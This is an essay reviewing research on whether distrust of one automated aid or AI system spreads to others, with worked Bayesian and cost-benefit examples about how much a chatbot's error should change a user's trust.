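Winter, Rice and Reid (2014) studied airline passengers, who know less than an operator about how the parts of a system fit together. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, they had 98 people in Europe imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks fell by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Everyone then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing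 gear and the video screen on the seat.

Passengers' trust ratings fell after the masks failed. For most of the other devices, including the landing gear, they fell nearly as much as for the masks. The evidence that the size of the drop differed between devices was borderline (p = 0.066).

Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans and ran another in which 120 Americans imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. This time the drops in trust clearly differed between devices, presumably because the faulty one lost the most. Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust also spread to the cruise control, the brakes and other working parts.

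The study's main statistical test is weaker evidence that distrust spreads than it seems. It compares average trust across all five devices, including the one that failed, so the result could be significant even if people lost trust only in that device. The relevant evidence is the separate averages for the working devices.

Of about a dozen characteristics, including age, education and fear of flying, only how negatively people felt about automation failing predicted how much trust they lost in the devices that hadn't failed. It accounted for 21% of the variation among the 49 people who imagined the faulty masks. This finding adds little, because saying you hate it when automation fails is close to saying that a failure lowers your trust. Participants also answered that question after reading about a failure.

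In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice extended the survey to cover trust in airline staff, with 392 participants from the United States and India. Participants rated the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the chief executive. The failed masks lowered trust in the other devices and also in the crew and the airline's management. Americans gave more extreme answers than Indians, and participants' emotions explained part of the effect.

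Connecting the failed device with the others may be more logical than Winter and colleagues think when they call it somewhat illogical. If the masks fell because the airline skimps on maintenance, the same neglect could affect the landing gear, just as a newspaper that checks no facts gets both its physics and its foreign news wrong. Poor maintenance doesn't explain a lower opinion of the flight attendants so easily, so the emotional explanation seems more likely there.

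The participants in these studies only imagined being passengers and gave ratings. A real passenger who distrusts the landing gear can't stop relying on it in mid-air, though she might choose another airline next time. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act as they say they would, but point out that the theory began with the gauge experiments, which measured behaviour and found that distrust changed which advice people followed.

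### A voice for every room

If distrust spreads because people see several aids as one system, making the aids seem distinct should keep it from spreading. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) tested this in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. In each room, the students could move a slider themselves or let a voice assistant set the lights. Half the students had a single assistant that handled all four rooms, while the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

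In the first 12 rounds, every assistant worked perfectly. In the next 48, the living-room lights were correct only 60% of the time, while the lights in the other three rooms were always correct. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of rounds in which students let the automation handle a room.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
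|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use, other three rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room. Trust in the other rooms fell slightly, but that drop could be due to chance. With one voice, trust in the other rooms also changed, but it rose by about 20 points.

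Lopez and colleagues count the change as a sign of system-wide trust, because the students' opinion of three perfect aids shifted when a fourth got worse. But they define system-wide trust as losing trust in the other parts, and these students' trust in the other aids rose. The three perfect aids may have looked better beside a bad one, and Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study that found something similar. Or the students may have been adjusting to the evidence, since they rated perfect aids below 50 out of 100 after the first 12 rounds and then saw many more successes.

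A third group, with one voice and no faults, would have helped distinguish between those explanations. Catching up can't be the full explanation, because the students in the four-voice group saw the same successes and their trust didn't rise.

The voices had less effect on what people did. The averages suggest that students who heard one voice turned more to the good rooms, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.295). Giving a chatbot's legal and arithmetic functions different voices might therefore change what users say about them more than whether users act on their answers. The separate voices would also hide that both functions depend on the same model.

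### Why the experiments disagree

Lopez and colleagues point out that the field has no theory of when people will judge aids separately and when they will judge them as a group. The earliest experiments, by Lee and Moray in the 1990s, used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. When one of them sometimes failed, people's trust in the other two did not change. Most later studies, with gauges or drones, found that a bad aid lowered trust in good ones.

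Time may partly explain why some studies find component-specific trust and others don't. Lee and Moray's participants came back over several days, while few experiments lasting about one session have found it. Expertise may have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that knowledge can limit the spread of distrust.

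Pressure is another possible cause. Many of the later experiments gave people a hard task, a second task or a deadline. People without time to judge eight aids separately may have to accept or reject them together. The students in the smart-home experiment had no time limit and could always move the sliders themselves. A tenant reading about her lease at home is in much the same position, but a solicitor with a filing due in an hour is under time pressure.

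Making the aids look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop distrust from spreading. According to Lopez and colleagues, Kluck and others found that it spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. In another experiment, Walliser and others gave people separate feedback on each component. People then trusted the components to different degrees, but one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones.

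Researchers would class that last result as system-wide trust, because any influence from one aid on another counts. The label therefore covers both a person who treats all the aids as identical and a person who lowers their trust in a good aid by two points out of a hundred. Keller and Rice described something close to the first case, while Lopez and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a smaller loss of trust in the good aids than in the bad one. Studies may disagree partly because they sort people into two kinds, when the useful measure is how much trust changed.

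Distrust does harm when it spreads to a good aid. In a simulated flight task by Bean, Rice and Keller, which Lopez and colleagues summarise, people who trusted or distrusted the aids as a unit did worse with every subsystem, whether it was reliable or not. Distrusting the whole system can still be right in some plants. Lopez and colleagues note that if a process is safe only when all its controls work, an operator should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable.

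### Errors on easy tasks

The gauge experiments varied how often an aid failed. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson instead varied how easy the failed task looked. Their participants searched for targets with an automated aid, which missed targets that a person could easily see for some participants and only difficult ones for others.

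People who had seen the easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult searches, where they most needed help, and they performed worse. In a second experiment, the effects were similar whether the easy errors were misses or false alarms.

This resembles what happens when a chatbot miscounts some mugs and its user then doubts its answer to a hard question. It also shows a change in behaviour, which Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment didn't measure. As with human projection, participants seem to have reasoned that anything that misses an obvious target must be hopeless at finding a hidden one. But the easy and hard searches were versions of one task, so missing a plain target is a better reason to doubt a detector on hidden targets than to doubt it on an unrelated subject such as property law.

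### Giving up on an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied a different reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They had people forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, and let them tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, often themselves. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

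*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises research on how people respond to advice from algorithms and humans. When people know nothing about the two advisers' records, they are about equally willing to follow either, but after seeing mistakes they abandon the algorithm faster.

Later experiments found limits to this. Longoni and colleagues also summarise work by Berger and others, which found that the difference disappeared when the algorithm could learn. Dietvorst and colleagues later reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. For some tasks, such as estimating quantities, people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's from the start.

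A chatbot's user can push back, rephrase and ask again, which may give her some of the control that made people tolerate an imperfect model. But a chatbot that keeps saying "seventeen" has three e's despite repeated corrections gives her reason to doubt that it can learn.

Algorithm aversion concerns one system on one kind of task, so it doesn't show that distrust spreads. But if people react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a person's, an AI blunder could leave them with more distrust to carry over to other subjects.

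### From one system to another

Longoni and colleagues tested whether an error by one algorithm makes people distrust a different one. They ran 13 studies, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants. In the first, people read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care in Arkansas had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

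Those who read about the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.32, and those who read about the person gave 4.84. Two more studies, one with a sample matched to the American population and one with people who worked or had trained in technology, also found gaps of about half a point, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the algorithm group will be more pessimistic than one from the other group about 60% of the time.

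Everyone in those three studies read about a failure, so the gap could partly reflect what people thought of algorithms in government before reading about it.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people thinking that algorithms are more alike than human clerks are. Psychologists have long found that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. This would make people more likely to generalize from one faulty algorithm than from one bad clerk.

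A study with 502 people supports this. Everyone was first told that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, so that both groups would start from the same expectation. Those who then read about a failed algorithm rated how alike algorithms are at 5.60 out of 7, while the others rated how alike people are at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference.

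But participants judged the second algorithm before they rated how similar algorithms are to each other. Some may have rated them as similar to justify the judgment they had just made.

The next study provides better evidence because it changed the belief directly. Some of its 403 participants read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. The others did not read this.

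| Average expected errors (1 to 7) | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Differences stressed | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Stressing the differences between the algorithms removed most of the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. A general dislike of algorithms wouldn't explain this, because people who simply disliked them should have kept expecting more errors from the algorithm. But the description told participants outright that the algorithms were unlikely to resemble one another, so some may have given the answer they thought was wanted.

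In another study, people were no more pessimistic about an algorithm than about a person if a human would make the final decision. This is weaker evidence about the spread of distrust, because participants may just have reasonably thought that a calculation is less likely to be wrong if somebody checks it.

The effect also varied between people. In a study of 400 people, it appeared only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology, a threshold slightly below the average score. The effect also extended to people's plans. Parents and expectant parents who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for family benefits calculated by an algorithm in their own state than those who had read about a person's failure. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. Nobody had to fill in an application, so this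 measures only what they said they would do.

These studies suggest that a blunder by one chatbot could lower trust in its rivals. Longoni and colleagues doubt that government algorithms are alike, since different agencies and contractors build them. Chatbots have more in common, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A user who sees one miscount the mugs therefore has some reason to expect the same from another.

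The studies provide less evidence about unrelated subjects, because the second algorithm nearly always did much the same job as the first. No participant had to decide, for example, whether an algorithm that botched benefit payments could be trusted to explain a lease. Several of the stories also described a system that got most of its calculations wrong, which is far worse than a single blunder.

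Distrust may spread differently after wrongdoing than after incompetence. In *The AI Double Standard*, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that behaved immorally. In the first of two experiments, they thought worse of that assistant and of assistants like it in general, and the spread was about as strong for humans as for chatbots. In the second, where the assistant had a name, a human's misconduct no longer lowered participants' opinion of other people, but an AI's still lowered their opinion of other AIs. The name seems to have made participants see the human as an individual.

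The double standard therefore rests mostly on the second experiment. It also doesn't fit well with other research that Longoni and colleagues review, which found that people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible and more forgiving of a company whose algorithm had caused harm. People may blame a single AI less than they would blame a person and still hold what it did against other AIs.

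## Whether people lower their trust too much or too little

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational, and found that their participants carried over 3 to 4.3 points out of every 10. Their standard is nearly right for a user who already knows her model well. But someone who knows nothing about the system has good reason to carry over about as much as the participants did, or more.

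### Starting afresh with each subject

Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset her beliefs about an AI whenever she starts a new task, because its performance can vary so much between tasks. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, applies a similar standard, called choice independence, to people who write with an AI in more than one language. A writer violates it if the AI's mistakes in one language make her use it less in another. The paper suggests that errors in Spanish may discourage people from using an AI in English more than errors in Chinese would. That would be sensible if a model's performance in Spanish predicts its performance in English better than its performance in Chinese does.

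Bayes' rule doesn't require users to reset their trust when the task changes. The Bayesian model that Biswas and colleagues use counts right and wrong answers separately for each task, which assumes that the AI's reliability on one task is unrelated to its reliability on another. A user who thinks that systems good at one thing tend to be good at others should carry over part of what she has learned to a new task. The participants had reason to do this because they knew nothing about the assistant's reputation and couldn't look it up without a name, so seven grammar mistakes in ten answers were some evidence about whether it was competent at all.

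In the experiment itself, participants would still have done better by resetting their trust between tasks. Each participant saw accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90% once each, so the accuracy of the next task averaged 75% after the 30% task and 45% after the 90% task. Anyone who carried their impression forward moved their estimate in the wrong direction, though they couldn't have known that.

An economic model of uneven AI provides a stronger case for the zero standard. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents all possible tasks as a line, with points where the AI knows the answer. Between these points the AI has to interpolate, and its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps. The points are scattered at random with a fixed average density, so the width of one gap doesn't depend on the width of another far away.

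A user who knows the density therefore learns nothing about distant tasks from an error, because she already knew that there were some wide gaps. She is right to keep the same trust in the AI on those tasks. A user who doesn't know the density should take the same error as a sign that the points may be sparse everywhere, and should lower her trust on distant tasks too.

### From ranks to percentage points

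Under the regression formula, a change of one point in the estimate for subject A should change the estimate for subject B by $r\sigma_B/\sigma_A$ points. Epoch AI's 0.68, the median correlation between benchmarks in different categories, is a correlation between ranks, so it doesn't show that people should carry over 6.8 points out of 10. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, and the order is the same whether the best model leads by one point or by thirty.

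If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 corresponds to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of about 0.70. That figure then has to be multiplied by the ratio of the spreads, which changes it far more than the conversion from rank correlation does.

| What the user knows about the system | Correlation | Spread in the new subject, relative to the old | Justified carry-over of a 10-point change |
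|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | Half | 3.5 points |
| Nothing | 0.70 | Equal | 7 points |
| Nothing | 0.70 | Double | 14 points |
| Rough age and size | 0.50 | Equal | 5 points |
| General level | 0 (leftover) | Any | 0 points |

The observed drop in trust of 3 to 4.3 points is too small for an unknown system if reliability varies equally in both subjects, and about right if it varies half as much in the new one. The drop is too large for a model whose general reliability the user already knows.

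Even this adjustment assumes that one slope fits the whole range of scores. Epoch AI used ranks because it expected curved relationships between benchmarks, partly because scores bunch together as a test becomes too easy. Among the best models, a 10-point gap on one test might go with a two-point gap on another. A proper comparison would need a range of assistants' percentage scores on grammar, travel planning and picture questions, with a line fitted to the part of the range that covers the assistants people use. Epoch's categories of mathematics, coding and reasoning are a rough substitute.

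The human figure needs adjusting too, because it partly reflects differences between trusting and wary people. The formula describes the change in the next starting estimate divided by the change in the closing estimate that produced it. Because the tasks came in random order, we can estimate the first change from how much higher people started after a task with 90% accuracy than after one with 30%, which was about 5 points. Biswas and colleagues don't report the second change, but their regression coefficients imply that it was only about 10 points.

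By that calculation, people carried over roughly half of what they had learned, which is close to the justified amount for an unfamiliar system. The estimate is crude because it combines coefficients from two kinds of regression, and the uncertainty in the 5 points alone would allow anything from a quarter to four fifths. If it is roughly right, the participants' bigger mistake was to learn too little from the ten answers they had watched. Whether the AI giving those answers was terrible or excellent changed their closing estimates by only 10 points.

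### What people think goes together

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared the correlations people believe in with the real ones. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores.

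Participants thought the AI's abilities in the four topics were much more closely linked than another person's, although the real links were nearly the same. After the first round with a less accurate AI, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. By the end, participants saw some differences between topics, but their estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it where it was strong and overrated it where it was weak.

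To match the AI's scores to those of real people, the researchers in this study chose language models separately for each topic, so a participant's "AI system" could be several different models. A single real model may well have more closely linked abilities than a person does, so participants may have reasonably expected the AI's performance on one topic to predict its performance on another. That justification weakens as feedback accumulates. By the end, participants had seen results on nearly 50 questions per topic, enough to judge the AI on each topic by those results rather than by its overall average.

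### Too much weight on some errors, too little on others

The people who relied less on seven perfect gauge aids because another was faulty made a clearer mistake. It is harder to say whether people overreact to absurd-looking errors, and the experiments had conflicting results on how much absurdity matters.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated an AI that had to spot anyone near a railway track. They took off about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and about 12 more when a human would easily have seen the person, so most of the penalty was for missing anyone at all. Participants were rating the AI's past performance, not predicting its future performance, and it is reasonable to rate a miss harshly however hard the person was to see.

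Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

Errors on easy diagrams lowered the average bid by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, and that difference could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger effect. They suggest that people don't mind an AI's strange weaknesses if they are easy to learn. For example, people don't distrust a calculator because it can't hold a conversation. Failing on easy diagrams is also an easy pattern to learn, but a chatbot's blunders rarely follow such a clear pattern.

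The easy errors did have a larger effect on what participants said they expected from AI in general. They also lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when there were five such errors. That result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, but it suggests that blunders reduce trust most among people who know least about AI.

Repeated errors had a surprisingly small effect. The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who took those records at face value would value a try at 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a fall of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. That could be a sensible response from people with firm opinions. Bayes' rule gives a 6-cent fall if they gave their earlier opinion as much weight as the results of about 23 diagrams. Participants also had to write their own instructions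 to the tool, which might work better or worse than the instructions used to produce its record.

Biswas and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because they asked how firm people's opinions were and still found that people changed them only about half as much as they should. So the same person can distrust a good aid because a neighbouring one keeps failing, and also give too little weight to the failing aid's tenth error.

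Whether a fall in trust is too large also depends on how much the person trusted the system before the error. In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, although it got 18% of the problems wrong. Suppose a user expects a system to be right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 82%, and she gives her estimate as much weight as 20 observed answers. One error should lower her estimate to about 94%. If it falls to 82%, she has overreacted to that error, but her estimate is now accurate.

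### When the model does something impressive

The same formula applies when success in one subject raises trust in another, as when someone trusts a model on law because it is brilliant at mathematics. In the earlier example, a wrong answer in arithmetic lowered the estimate for leases by about 2 points, while a right answer to the same kind of question would raise it by about 0.2. A success on a very hard problem can count for more, but it should hardly change a user's opinion of the model's legal advice once she knows the model's general level. Most people who hear that a model has proved a famous theorem already know that it is one of the best available, so they have already taken most of that evidence into account.

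Someone who dismisses a miscount as irrelevant to leases can't consistently cite the model's theorems as a reason to trust it on leases, unless she can argue that the two have different causes. She can argue this for counting letters, because tokenization affects spelling but has little to do with contracts, while long chains of reasoning matter in both mathematics and law. That argument supports trusting the model's reasoning about a clause, but not its memory for local housing rules.

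An AI's impressive successes may mislead people more easily than its blunders do. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a problem's difficulty affected people's estimates more after a success than after a failure, though the choice of test problem may explain some of that difference.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user learns the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic problems, so all its answers are right. She sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

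### When two points should change what a user does

A justified fall in trust needn't change anything the user does. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer would cost her $L$, that checking the answer costs $c$, and that a check catches a share $d$ of errors. If she believes that the answer is right with probability $p$, she should check it when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L>c$$

A tenant lowers her estimate of her chatbot's accuracy on questions about her lease from 95% to 93% after it miscounts some mugs. The table uses invented costs and assumes that a check catches every error.

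| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a check | Expected loss without a check, at 95% | Expected loss without a check, at 93% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When should she put the bins out? | £20 | £5 | £1 | £1.40 | Never check |
| May she repaint the hall? | £1,000 | £60 | £50 | £70 | Check only at 93% |
| Can she leave early without paying? | £6,000 | £60 | £300 | £420 | Always check |

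The miscount should change her behaviour only for the hall. She should have been asking a solicitor about leaving early even before the miscount, and the bins aren't worth a phone call at either figure. Even for the hall, the decision depends on how good the check is. If a solicitor's quick look would catch only 80% of errors, it would save an expected £56 at 93%, less than its £60 cost.

Small mistakes about how far to trust the chatbot also waste little money. If the true figure for the hall is still 95%, she spends £60 to avoid an expected loss of £50, which wastes £10. Misjudging the chatbot's accuracy by two percentage points cannot waste more than 2% of what is at stake on a question.

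A large mistake in her estimate can lead her to the wrong decision. If she treats the miscount as proof that the chatbot can't count at all, and lowers her estimate for leases from 95% to 54%, she will pay £60 to check an answer where an error would cost her £150. Her real expected loss without the check was £7.50. Trusting the chatbot too much can cost more. If it is right about leases only 80% of the time and she still believes it is 95%, she will skip the £60 check on the hall and take an expected loss of £200.

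Gans's model has a similar threshold. A user who can't tell where the AI is reliable should use it only if its average error is low enough, given the stakes and the effort of checking its answers. He points out that people may therefore avoid a tool that would be valuable for many of their tasks, because they fear a rare disaster on the others.

### Making trust specific to a subject

Gans uses a bridge to illustrate the value of knowing where an AI is reliable. The pylons are the things the AI knows, and the spans between them alternate between 2 and 8 metres, for an average of 5. But someone walking across spends 80% of her time on the long spans, so the average length of the span under her feet is 6.8 metres. If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, the 5-metre average wrongly suggests that she can cross. Twice as many pylons would halve every span, but she would still spend 80%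 of her time on the longer ones. If she can see the pylons, she can use the AI for the short spans and do the rest another way.

Stating the AI's confidence in each answer is one way to show people where it is likely to be wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several kinds of support for people making decisions with an AI. When people saw its confidence level, they were better at relying on it when it was right and not when it was wrong. Detailed explanations of its reasoning hardly changed how much they relied on it, although they found the explanations helpful.

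This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the danger of overstated confidence. A chatbot that claims to be 95% sure about both sums and leases, but is right about leases only 65% of the time, would make its users less able to match their trust to the subject.

The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on which part of the answer it refers to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of uncertainty for individual tokens, relations within an answer and the whole answer. Marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking, which is worrying for someone who needs to look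 up a clause.

Earlier experiments that marked uncertain tokens had more encouraging results. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews that research and reports that the marking reduced overreliance, though it often slowed people down and didn't consistently help them rely on the right answers. It adds that simple, permanent disclaimers can be effective, and that sources people can verify help them reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

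Relying on an AI less is different from relying on it more selectively. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how much people rely on an AI from how well they can tell when to rely on it. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment suggests that asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can improve how much they rely on it without necessarily improving their ability to tell when they should. A disclaimer under every answer is similarly limited, because it may make a tenant more careful about her lease but will make her equally careful about sums that the chatbot nearly always gets right.

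Telling people where an AI fails has had mixed results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), these descriptions made people more accurate on tasks involving reviews and birds, but not satellite images. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested lessons on when to rely on an AI. On MMLU questions, which cover many subjects, people using the AI got about 75% right with or without the lessons. The AI scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, so there may have been little to gain from knowing when to overrule it.

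None of these experiments tested whether the display or lesson stopped an error in one subject from lowering trust in another. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" and the separate smart-home voices come closest, but they changed how the AI appeared rather than what people knew about its record. Biswas and colleagues propose showing reliability indicators for each kind of task and running tallies, such as 8 out of 10 answers verified in this session, but haven't tested either.

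Such an indicator ought to help, because evidence from other subjects should matter less when the chatbot has a good record in the subject at hand. Suppose the chatbot displays a tested record of 190 right answers out of 200 on questions about leases. An arithmetic error that would otherwise justify lowering the tenant's estimate for leases by 2 points should then lower it by only about 0.2 points. This holds only if the 200 questions resemble hers and the company repeats the test whenever it changes the model.
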